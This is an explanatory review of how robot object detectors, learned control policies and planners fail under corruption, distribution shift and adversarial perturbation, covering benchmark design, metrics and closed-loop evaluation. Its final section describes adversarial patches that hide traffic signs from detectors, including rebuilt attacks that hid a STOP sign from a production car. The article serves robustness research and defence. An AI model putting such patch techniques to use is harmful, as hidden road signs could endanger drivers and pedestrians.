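# How robot perception, learned control and task planning fail under perturbation

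## The three kinds of method in a robot and what robustness means for each

Robots and automated vehicles act on the physical world through several pieces of software that work together. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such machines fail, describes the usual arrangement as a stack of layers. A perception layer builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. A decision layer combines that picture with the user's instruction and decides what to do, and a control layer produces the signals that drive the motors. For the decision layer, engineers have used a symbolic planner that searches through explicit rules, a policy learned from data, or a large language model. Researchers call all of these systems "embodied AI".

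Robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working when conditions change but the task stays the same. Any change of this kind is a perturbation, whether it affects the system's input, its commands, its surroundings or its dynamics (the physics that links a motor command to a movement). Examples include a fogged lens, a slippery floor and an unfamiliar wording of a familiar request. Detectors, policies and planners have different inputs and outputs, so the same perturbation can make one fail without affecting another.

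### A robot fetches a mug

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to bring a mug from the cupboard to the table. The detector receives a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it and their positions. The planner receives the goal and the facts that follow from this list, and returns steps in order: drive to the cupboard, open the door, pick up the mug, drive to the table, put the mug down. A policy carries out each step. It receives the latest camera image and the robot's joint angles, returns one small movement of the arm, and repeats this many times a second.

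One error in any of the three is enough to make the errand fail. Glare on the mug can make the detector miss it, leaving the planner with nothing to fetch. If the mug is a little further left than it ever was in training, the policy may close the gripper on air or push the mug off the shelf. If somebody has shut a cupboard door that the planner's facts still list as open, the plan will have no step for opening it, and the arm will hit the door even though the policy carries out its part correctly.

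Some failures occur when one part of the robot hands over to another. *DeepInsight* (2026) tested a complete guide robot and traced about 8% of the failures to cases where the navigation software reported success but the robot's position or view did not meet the conditions for the next task. In the kitchen, the robot would have parked in front of the cupboard but out of reach of the mug.

### What the detector returns

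A detector marks each object with a bounding box, a rectangle around the object in the image, and attaches a class ("mug") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps a mug that scores 0.6 in good light but discards it when glare lowers the score to 0.45. A lower threshold would keep the mug in glare but would also let through more false alarms, such as a flowerpot labeled "mug".

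Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes people have drawn. They measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a set value. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over the object classes.

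A detector's score depends heavily on the required IoU. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) followed the conventions of two existing image collections, requiring an IoU of 50% for PASCAL VOC and averaging over requirements from 50% to 95% for COCO. The same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 80.5 on PASCAL VOC and 36.3 on COCO. The images also differ, but even apart from that, the two scores are on different scales and aren't directly comparable.

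mAP also does not weigh errors by their consequences. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, points out that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while failing to detect a distant one may be harmless. Position errors can be as bad as misses. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with objects that are nearer than the software reports, because in both cases the vehicle treats a dangerous situation as safe.

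### What the policy returns

The standard mathematical description of a policy's task is the Markov decision process. It has four main ingredients:

- a set of states *s*, each a full description of the situation (where the mug, the arm and the door are);
- a set of actions *a* (move the wrist 1 cm forward, close the gripper);
- transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
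- a reward, a number for each step, such as 1 when the mug reaches the table and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of people doing the task, without using a reward.

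A real robot never receives the full state. Its camera images and joint readings don't directly record the mug's weight or the water on its handle. These hidden quantities still matter because, as Ma and colleagues stress, the same action can lead to very different results in different physical states. A grip that lifts a dry mug may drop a wet one. A perturbation can therefore affect a policy in several ways. Noise in a joint reading changes the observation, a delay changes the action that the motors carry out, and a wet handle changes the transitions.

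### What the planner returns

A symbolic planner describes the state as a set of facts and the goal as facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For "pick up the mug", the preconditions might be that the robot is at the cupboard, the door is open, the mug is inside and the gripper is empty. The effects are that the mug is in the gripper and no longer in the cupboard. The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true before that action and the goal is true after the last one.

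A symbolic plan can be flawless for the kitchen described in the planner's rules but useless in the robot's actual kitchen. A detector, by contrast, often gets worse gradually, with its confidence falling as the image degrades. An LLM planner, a language model that writes out the steps as text, may also include impossible steps, because generating a step as text doesn't guarantee that it can be carried out.

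*CREATE* (2026), a study of hardware faults in robots, injected random bit errors into a planner and a controller. It attributes the planner's low tolerance for these errors partly to how rarely the robot calls it. Because each call guides many later steps, a single misleading instruction can produce a long run of wrong actions.

Some recent systems combine perception and control in one network. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, for example, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It produces no list of objects for an engineer to inspect when the gripper misses, so benchmarks for these models have to vary the input images, instructions and joint readings.

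### Corruption, distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

A corruption is a perturbation that arises without an attacker, such as blur, fog, sensor noise or a delayed command. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common image corruptions as changes to a picture's appearance that don't change its meaning. An adversarial perturbation comes from a search for something that makes the system fail, such as a sticker with a pattern tuned until the detector no longer detects the mug.

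Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur with or without corruption. Steam in the kitchen is a corruption, and it is also a distribution shift if the training images contained no steam. A sharp, well-lit picture of a kitchen in an unfamiliar style is a shift without corruption.

The contrast between chance and search leads to two measures of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote them down for an image classifier *f*, a program that assigns a label *y* to an image *x*. Corruption robustness is the average-case measure:

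average over corruptions *c* of P( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* )

Here each corruption *c* ideally counts as often as it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is commonly a worst-case measure:

minimum over changes δ smaller than *b* of P( *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* )

The bound *b* keeps the change small. For the mug, the average case is how often the robot finds it over a year of steam, glare and greasy lenses, and the worst case is whether any small change would make the robot miss it. A detector can do well on average and still have a worst-case score close to zero, because the one damaging pattern almost never arises by chance. The worst case is also harder to measure, because finding a damaging change proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

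How well a tester can search for damaging changes depends on their access to the system. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides this access into levels. In white-box testing, the tester has the system's full design and parameters and can use them to work out which change does the most damage. In black-box testing, the tester can only supply inputs and observe the outputs.

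Testers don't have to search for corruptions, but they do have to agree on how strong to make them. Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark from 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, and discouraged researchers from training on them. If a model has been trained on the benchmark's corruptions, such as snow, its score is little guide to how it would perform under a disturbance that wasn't in its training data.

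### Clean score, perturbed score and relative robustness

The clean score is performance without the perturbation, and the perturbed score is performance with it, under otherwise equal conditions. Their ratio is relative robustness:

relative robustness = perturbed score ÷ clean score

If the robot delivers the mug in 90% of runs in a clean test and in 45% when steam fills the kitchen, its relative robustness is 45 ÷ 90 = 50%.

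The ratio is misleading on its own. Another robot might succeed in 50% of clean runs and 40% of steamy ones, which gives it a relative robustness of 80%, yet it would deliver fewer mugs in either kitchen. The same effect appears on a smaller scale with real detectors in the COCO results of Michaelis and colleagues. Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 under corruption, a relative score of 50.2%. Cascade R-CNN, a more elaborate design, scored higher both before and after corruption, at 40.4 and 20.1, but its relative score was lower, at 49.7%.

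A perturbed score alone can also mislead, because a high one may only reflect a high clean score. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) notes that a model with a higher average score under corruption may still deteriorate faster than another. Michaelis and colleagues therefore require anyone who enters a detector in their benchmark to report the clean score, the perturbed score and the ratio between them. A reader can calculate the ratio from the two scores but cannot recover either score from the ratio alone.

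Even the pair of scores can miss a change in behaviour if each score only counts successes. A robot might lift a mug cleanly with normal input and drag it along the shelf with perturbed input, yet both runs would count as successes. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines only successful runs and compares the robot's behaviour in them with and without perturbed input.

### Why the error on single images does not predict failure in use

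All these scores are easiest to collect on stored data. A researcher shows the system recorded images one at a time, compares each answer with the right one and reports an error rate. That error rate predicts performance much less well on a working robot, which runs in a closed loop where each action changes what its sensors pick up next.

One reason is that where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. If a detector misses the mug in 5% of images and the misses are scattered, software that remembers the mug's last position can fill the gaps. If the misses all fall in the two seconds when the gripper closes, the errand fails. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched in simulated driving for false perception outputs that kept a very high detection score but made the planner break a driving rule, for example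 by causing a collision. They found such outputs for two different planners. The search shows that these outputs exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur on real roads.

Policies face an additional problem because their mistakes affect what they encounter next. A small error in movement changes the later images, the position of the mug and the contact between mug and fingers, and may lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a simple model of this in which each error raises the chance of error at every later step by a fixed amount. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by 30 percentage points per error, it reaches 100% after three errors.

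Feedback can also make a task more likely to succeed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates the odds for a task of five steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the robot never checks its work, it completes the task with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Adding a checker that is right 93% of the time and allowing up to five retries raises that probability to 0.91, with the same success rate per step.

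Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two driving models with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, examined four types of policy for picking up a ball with a low-cost arm and dropping it in a basket. Using trained policies and the results of 930 runs on the real arm from an earlier study, Cowling measured how far the policies' movements departed from 25 demonstrations kept out of training, and compared that error with the results of the runs. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

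In 96% of that policy's runs, the arm never left its rest position. The recorded demonstrations began with a short idle period before the operator moved. Cowling reports matched comparisons in which cutting these periods from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The held-out demonstrations could not have exposed the fault, because the operator in them always eventually moved.

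The study is limited to one task on one arm, in a room dimmer than the one in the demonstrations. The error also spans more future steps for some policies than for others, which accounts for part of the reversed ranking. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between SmolVLA and π0.5, which had nearly equal errors over the same 50 steps (4.98 and 5.11). Yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference in success came from runs in which SmolVLA's arm failed to start.

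Recorded data can still help in judging a policy. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that in simulated tasks, lower error generally accompanied higher success but did not guarantee it, and the paper still calls for repeated closed-loop runs to judge what a policy can do. The choice of measure also matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites work on 15 grasping models in which a score designed to predict success from logged data ranked the models almost as real trials did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). A more conventional error measure reached 0.48.

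### How surveys divide the failures

Surveys classify failures in different ways. Xing and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by origin, into external ones such as changing surroundings or an attacker, internal ones such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and mixed ones where one kind aggravates the other, as when heat and humidity wear out the hardware. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts failures by the part affected, using five layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and the "agentic system" (memory, tool use and self-modification). An error in perception can spread through all of them, as when a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds data and middleware, the software that carries messages between the parts.

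Ma and colleagues argue that many failures have no single faulty part, though dividing a robot's methods by part makes it easy to look for one. In their account, small errors grow as they pass around the loop of perception, decision and action, and steps that are each safe can be unsafe in combination. That fits the example of the shut cupboard door better than a fault in any single layer does.

Most of this literature is about security. Nearly every row in Li and colleagues' table of threats is a form of attack, and ordinary fog or a slippery floor has no row of its own. Coverage of methods is also uneven. Xing and colleagues' section on failures specific to particular algorithms covers only language models and vision-language models, and lists invented facts, text matched to the wrong part of an image, confusion about the order of events, and noisy input. It omits conventional detectors,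 reinforcement learning policies and symbolic planners, although each has its own experiments and record of failure.

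## Object detectors on degraded images and in unfamiliar scenes

An object detector can fail because the image is poor, as when fog obscures a familiar road, or because the scene is unlike its training images, as in a sharp photograph of a sofa in a field. Researchers use different benchmarks for the two problems, but where they have counted errors by type, the most common error in both is that the detector returns no box for an object in plain view.

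### How a detector loses an object

Most detectors start with a backbone, a neural network that turns the image into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers describing one patch of the image, such as the rim of a mug or part of a shelf. Blur smears edges over many pixels, and noise adds false edges. Both make the mug's features weaker or harder to tell from the background.

The detector then forms candidate boxes from the features. Faster R-CNN (2015) marks regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. The YOLO family predicts boxes for the whole grid in one pass. DETR and its successors use a transformer network to fill a fixed number of slots, each with at most one object. If the mug's features are too weak, no candidate box fits the mug, and later steps cannot recover it.

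A candidate that does fit may still score below the confidence threshold. An engineer can recover it by lowering the threshold, but this won't recover a candidate that never formed.

The last step in many detectors is non-maximum suppression. Several candidate boxes usually cover the same mug, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that overlap it by more than a set amount. When two mugs stand close together, this can delete the only box on one of them. A degraded image can also give a badly placed box a higher score than a good one, and suppression then deletes the good one. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, do not use this step. Both detectors are trained to pair each object with a single box.

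### Missed, misplaced, mislabelled and invented objects

An object detector can miss a mug, draw a box that covers only half of it (a misplaced box), label it "bowl" (a mislabelled box), or draw a mug box on an empty shelf (an invented object). Benchmarks usually count only misses (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives). A misplaced or mislabelled box adds one to each count, because the box matches no real object and the real object has no matching box.

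In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) examined whether detectors missed people or misplaced the boxes around them in drone images for search and rescue. They applied nine synthetic corruptions, including smoke, flood glare, rain and low light, to two sets of aerial images and tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed for the corrupted ones, as a rescue team would have to. When a detector found the same person with and without the corruption, its box mostly stayed on the person, so the losses came from people it no longer detected.

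Low light impaired detection the most. At the highest severity level, which leaves about 4.5% of the light and corresponds to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. In rain, the same detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on one of the sets. mAP, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, showed the same pattern in low light, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the result. The result also held across repeated training runs with different random seeds.

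An operator can see a misplaced box, but when the detector misses a person in this way, its output looks the same as if nobody were there. A planner that works from the detector's list will likewise treat the missed object as absent. An attacker can deliberately cause the same error with a printed patch.

### How the benchmarks are built

Michaelis and colleagues built COCO-C in 2019 by applying Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to COCO photographs. Three corruptions add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four add blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or strong light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, so a full test runs the detector on 75 altered copies of the image set. The final score is the unweighted average of the 75 results.

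These filters don't account for distance, but real fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Kar and colleagues' 3D Common Corruptions (2022) use the scene's geometry. They include fog, blur from a camera moving across or into the scene, and blur from a lens focused too near or too far.

COCO-O, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, covers unfamiliar scenes. Its 6,782 images come from six visual domains, among them paintings, cartoons, sketches and handmade objects. Because a detector with a high clean score tends to do better on these images too, Mao and colleagues also defined effective robustness, which subtracts the expected part:

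effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

AP here is the same score as mAP. A detector that scores 50 on COCO and 25 on COCO-O has an effective robustness of 2.5, because the formula predicts 22.5 on COCO-O.

Automated vehicles often need 3D detectors, which use laser scans, camera images or both to place boxes around objects in space. To test these detectors, Dong and colleagues released KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C in 2023, made by applying 27 types of corruption to three driving datasets.

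Many of the detectors in these original papers are now outdated, but researchers still use the image sets, and papers from 2026 report new scores on COCO-C and COCO-O.

### Sixty-one detectors compared

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 detectors on COCO and PASCAL VOC. DetecBench, its detector benchmark, combines the 15 corruptions of COCO-C with eight 3D corruptions. It also includes adversarial perturbations from standard white-box methods, which change the pixels in many small steps. The paper's main measure of robustness to corruption is a detector's lowest mAP across the corruptions at severity level 3.

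On COCO, detectors that ranked high on clean images generally also ranked high under their worst corruption. Robustness to attack did not closely follow either ranking, but scores under the worst corruption were so low that the paper draws few conclusions from comparing them with the attack results.

The two rankings could agree even if every detector were fragile. If each one lost exactly 80% of its clean score, for example, the rankings would match perfectly. The paper reports that even the strongest detectors failed almost completely under some 3D corruptions, namely fog and the two kinds of camera motion. Under most other corruptions, scores were reasonable but well below the clean ones.

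The choice of backbone made a large difference to robustness. DDQ-DETR, a transformer-based detector, was relatively robust with a large Swin transformer backbone but very poor with ResNet50, an older convolutional network. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional backbone, came close to the Swin models, so the backbone doesn't have to be a transformer. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect.

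Scores on undistorted images also give little basis for choosing between similar detectors. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compared YOLO versions on such images and found a gap of only 2.26 points of mAP between the best and the worst.

### Severity curves for current detectors

Becker and colleagues measured how mAP changes over the five severity levels for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. They assigned each COCO validation image one type of corruption and used it at all five levels. As severity rose, mAP fell in a similar way for all four detectors. They also tested each corruption separately on YOLOv10 and found that the drop in mAP varied greatly between corruptions.

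The evaluation used a confidence threshold of 0.001, which keeps nearly every candidate detection. That is normal for measuring mAP, but a robot using this threshold would get far too many false detections. The curves therefore don't show how many objects a detector would miss in use.

The severity levels on the horizontal axis are also less informative than they appear. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) collected 59 ways of degrading an image from corruption benchmarks, research on how people judge image quality, and simulations of broken cameras. They then measured how much each severity level changes the image. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which falls as the altered pixels differ more from the originals.

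Two of these sources include Gaussian blur, but their severity levels don't match. Level 3 of the version from image-quality research has a PSNR of 27.4 dB, almost the same as the 27.5 dB at level 1 of the version from corruption benchmarks. Their scores on a learned measure of visual difference are also close, at 0.16 and 0.17. A detector that withstands level 3 blur in the first version may therefore have been tested on blur no stronger than level 1 in the second.

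Even within COCO-C, elastic distortion changes the image less at level 3 than at level 2 by the same measurements, although level 3 is meant to be more severe. It also moves parts of the object while the annotated boxes stay in place, so a detector can lose points for drawing a box that fits the distorted object.

The measured change in an image is not enough to predict how well a detector will perform on it. In AegisBench, heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), but on the lower-altitude images, YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

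### What ContextShift does to an object's surroundings

COCO-O changes many things at once. A cartoon dog, for example, differs from a photographed one in outline, colour, texture and background. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) was designed to change an object's relation to its surroundings while keeping its appearance. It uses two methods to produce 131,885 altered images from 4,952 COCO validation images.

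One method keeps the background and cuts out a single object, which the software rotates, moves or resizes before putting it back. A separate network fills the hole with plausible background. The other method keeps the objects and replaces everything around them with a plain colour, a gradient, a soft noise pattern, or a photograph of another place that contains no detectable objects.

For the photographs, the researchers needed a number for how well an object suits a place. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object *o* and a place *p* occur together with how often they would by chance:

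NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂[ P(*o*, *p*) ÷ (P(*o*) P(*p*)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(*o*, *p*)

The co-occurrence score for an object and a kind of place runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (together as often as chance) to 1 (always together). The scores are estimated from a detector's output on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. Pizza, for example, scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

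They then tested five detectors at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. Turning an object nearly doubled the average number of misses (+93.5%), and shrinking it more than doubled them (+106.2%). Just moving the object had a much smaller effect on AP. The table gives the results for images with a single object on a new photographic background.

| Detector | AP relative to clean images (1 = no loss) | Change in misses per image | Change in false alarms per image |
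|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90.2% | −60.8% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +151.5% | −33.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227.1% | −41.8% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +183.9% | −53.2% |
| YOLO26 | 0.93 | +158.6% | −47.8% |

All five detectors missed more objects and raised fewer false alarms, so they mostly returned fewer boxes rather than replacing correct boxes with wrong ones.

To find out at which step objects were lost, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for candidates that overlapped an object with an IoU of at least 50%, regardless of confidence. On the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a candidate fell by 22.5%. For objects that still had one, average confidence fell by only 3.3%. Most of the loss therefore occurred before the confidence threshold was applied, and lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall.

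Detectors did best on backgrounds where the object and place occur together about as often as chance would predict, rather than on the most suitable backgrounds. On the most suitable fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 9.9%. The researchers suggest that a familiar place narrows the range of lighting, size and position in which detectors recognise an object, and that a pasted object falls outside that range.

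Pasting could itself be the cause of this pattern, so they also sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by NPMI. AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least suitable fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most suitable fifth than in the middle. Pasting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, and the sorting doesn't control for that.

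### Equal losses of mAP, unequal numbers of misses

The detectors in this study looked almost equally fragile on COCO-O, with mAP losses between 49.6% and 50.8%. But on ContextShift's own images, their misses per image rose by between 23.5% and 71.8%.

The two ranges show that a detector's drop in score on COCO-O is a poor guide to how many objects it will miss when the surroundings change. Because the ranges come from different images, they are not evidence that mAP conceals misses within a single test.

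The table above is better evidence for that, because each row describes one detector on one set of images. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP although its misses more than tripled, whereas Deformable DETR kept only 81% although its misses didn't quite double. Some of this contrast may come from using percentages, since a detector with few misses on clean images needs only a few more to double them.

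One reason mAP can stay high when a detector misses more objects is that the detector may also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 mugs and raises 20 false alarms, but on new backgrounds it finds only 60 and raises 3. Misses have doubled from 20 to 40, but precision has risen from 80% to about 95%, which partly offsets the drop in recall in any score that combines the two.

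The other reason is that mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If fog halved every score, mAP would stay the same, but a robot with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would lose every object that had scored between 0.25 and 0.5.

mAP is reasonable for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. For a robot that already has one, the number of misses at that threshold is more informative, along with the number of false alarms, since a detector could avoid all misses by marking everything.

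### Do synthetic corruptions predict real conditions?

A common objection to benchmarks such as COCO-C is that simulated fog differs from real fog, so results on them may be a poor guide to performance outdoors. The evidence is mixed, and much of it isn't about detectors.

For semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found a strong correlation between scores on synthetic corruptions and scores on photographs of real adverse driving conditions. The paper's tests of detectors were all synthetic, so its claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones remains unproven for detection.

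Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested detection on real night images. In 300 images taken from drones, the system found 2 of 759 people, close to its zero recall in their synthetic low light, so the synthetic test had correctly indicated a severe failure. However, they don't claim that any of their severity levels matches a particular real event, and total failure is easier to predict than a loss of 20% or 30%.

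The synthetic images were much less useful as a remedy. Further training on the milder levels of synthetic low light raised recall at the most severe level by 0.06 to 0.19, but the gain didn't carry over to the real night images. Improvements on synthetic images therefore need to be tested on real ones before anyone relies on them.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. DETR came last on their index of weather robustness, at 0.69. DetecBench's results for transformers concern the backbone, whereas DETR is named after the transformer that turns features into boxes, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

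### What larger backbones and retraining gain

The largest gains come from backbones with far more pretraining. In *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a detector built on DINOv3 scores 54.9 on COCO-C and 66.3 on COCO-O. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The detector's effective robustness of 36.7 implies a clean score of about 65.6, so its relative robustness on COCO-C is about 84%, against 50% for Faster R-CNN in 2019. It loses nothing on COCO-O, while the detectors in the ContextShift study lost about half their mAP.

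This doesn't yet give a robot a robust detector. The system took 2.73 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. The 1.7 billion images used to train the backbone may also include many drawings and paintings, in which case COCO-O differs little from its training data. Chen and colleagues tried to improve the result without further training by rerunning some of the backbone's layers. This added 0.25 points on COCO-O and 0.09 on COCO-C, but nearly doubled the running time.

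Retraining on altered images takes fewer resources. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 manipulated images, roughly 9%, to the training set of a YOLO detector. All five versions they tried reduced misses on unaltered test images, by 8.9% to 21.1%. Average precision rose by only 1.1% to 2.6%, although the detectors returned 22% to 36% more boxes, some of which are probably false alarms. Retraining also had a drawback in AegisBench, where training on low-light images worsened performance under other corruptions by an amount that depended on the detector.

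A separate monitor may be able to warn when an image is too degraded for a detector. Becker and colleagues attached a small network to the detector's backbone and trained it to recognise degradation from the backbone's features. The warning score is the distance between an image's features and those typical of clean images. They measured how often a degraded image gets a higher warning score than a clean one, where 50% is chance. With YOLOv10, the monitor reached 88.6% at severity level 1 and 97.1% at level 5. The best signal based on a detector's own confidence reached 77.7% at level 5, partly because there are few confidence scores to use when the detector no longer finds boxes.

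Real weather was harder for the monitor. On one set of driving images, it reached 68.9% for heavy snow and 78.8% for heavy rain. Adding synthetic weather to its training helped in this case, raising these figures to 71.9% and 86.7%. The monitor detects degraded images rather than missed objects, and a detector can still overlook a pedestrian in a clear image.

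## Printed patches on traffic signs, in the laboratory and in commercial cars

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a detector fail when the camera sees it. It can be a sticker on a traffic sign, a poster beside the road or a print on a T-shirt. Similar patterns can also mislead VLA models. The camera image may still be sharp, so a monitor that looks for blur or fog may not raise a warning.

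An attacker can make a traffic sign detector miss a real sign, such as a STOP sign at a junction (a hiding attack), or report a sign that isn't there, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway (an appearing attack). The two attacks look about equally hard on a single image, but their difficulty differs in a moving car because many cars store the signs they have detected.

### Why a small pattern can outweigh the object

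A patch can completely change a small part of the image, whereas fog and sensor noise change the whole image by a limited amount. A detector's features are weighted sums of pixel values, and a pattern that closely matches the weights can produce a stronger response than a natural object of the same size.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that patches affect a detector looking for people. Some patches produce strong features of their own, which draw the detector's response away from the person and often cause false detections. Others weaken the person's features across the whole body. Either kind only has to push the person's score below the confidence threshold. In the paper's physical tests, average confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%.

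A patch also covers part of the object, which could explain some of the missed detections. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) by pasting white, random-noise and designed patches on objects in COCO photographs. YOLOv5 scored 53.75 mAP with the white patches and 60.10 with random noise, but only 23.61 with the designed pattern, so most of the damage came from the pattern.

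### Distance, angle and light

A sticker on a sign may fill only a few pixels at 30 metres and hundreds of times as many up close. It looks narrower from the side, and sun, shade and the printer all change its colours. A pattern tuned to one photograph may fail in another, so designers look for patterns that work on average over many simulated views. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues caution in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) that a good average doesn't guarantee success on the plain camera image.

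Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 types of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches lost much of their effect with distance, and average precision in detecting people rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patches. Detectors with a defence did worst when the camera was within about 30° of head-on.

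Some patches still work under these changes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches along the edges of traffic signs that fooled the recognition model they were made for in close to 80% of physical tests, even though the signs were A4 prints, much smaller than real ones. This model-level success rate counts the model's wrong answers to individual images. A driver would want to know how often the car still has the sign wrong when it has to act on it.

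### Thirty tests on four cars

Until 2024, only two of the main papers on sign attacks had tested them on a production car, and each used a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The four came from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers call the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which of the five they left out.

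Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks. They chose the three that had already worked in physical tests on models other than the ones they were made for: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. On the original kind of model, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

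The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed each patch against a public detector, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on the cars. C1 recognises only STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both. With a STOP sign and a 25 mph sign, that gives five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks and two public detectors make 30 combinations in total.

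The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the distance at which the car normally detects it. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show a STOP sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign while the car was passing it. Without patches, the cars displayed the right sign in every run.

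Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and the other two succeeded in all three runs. Both successful combinations hid the STOP sign from C2, one using RP₂ designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLOv5. C2 read the 25 mph sign correctly in every test. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

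The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its paper had reported fooling an unnamed production car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP₂ had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two perfect results.

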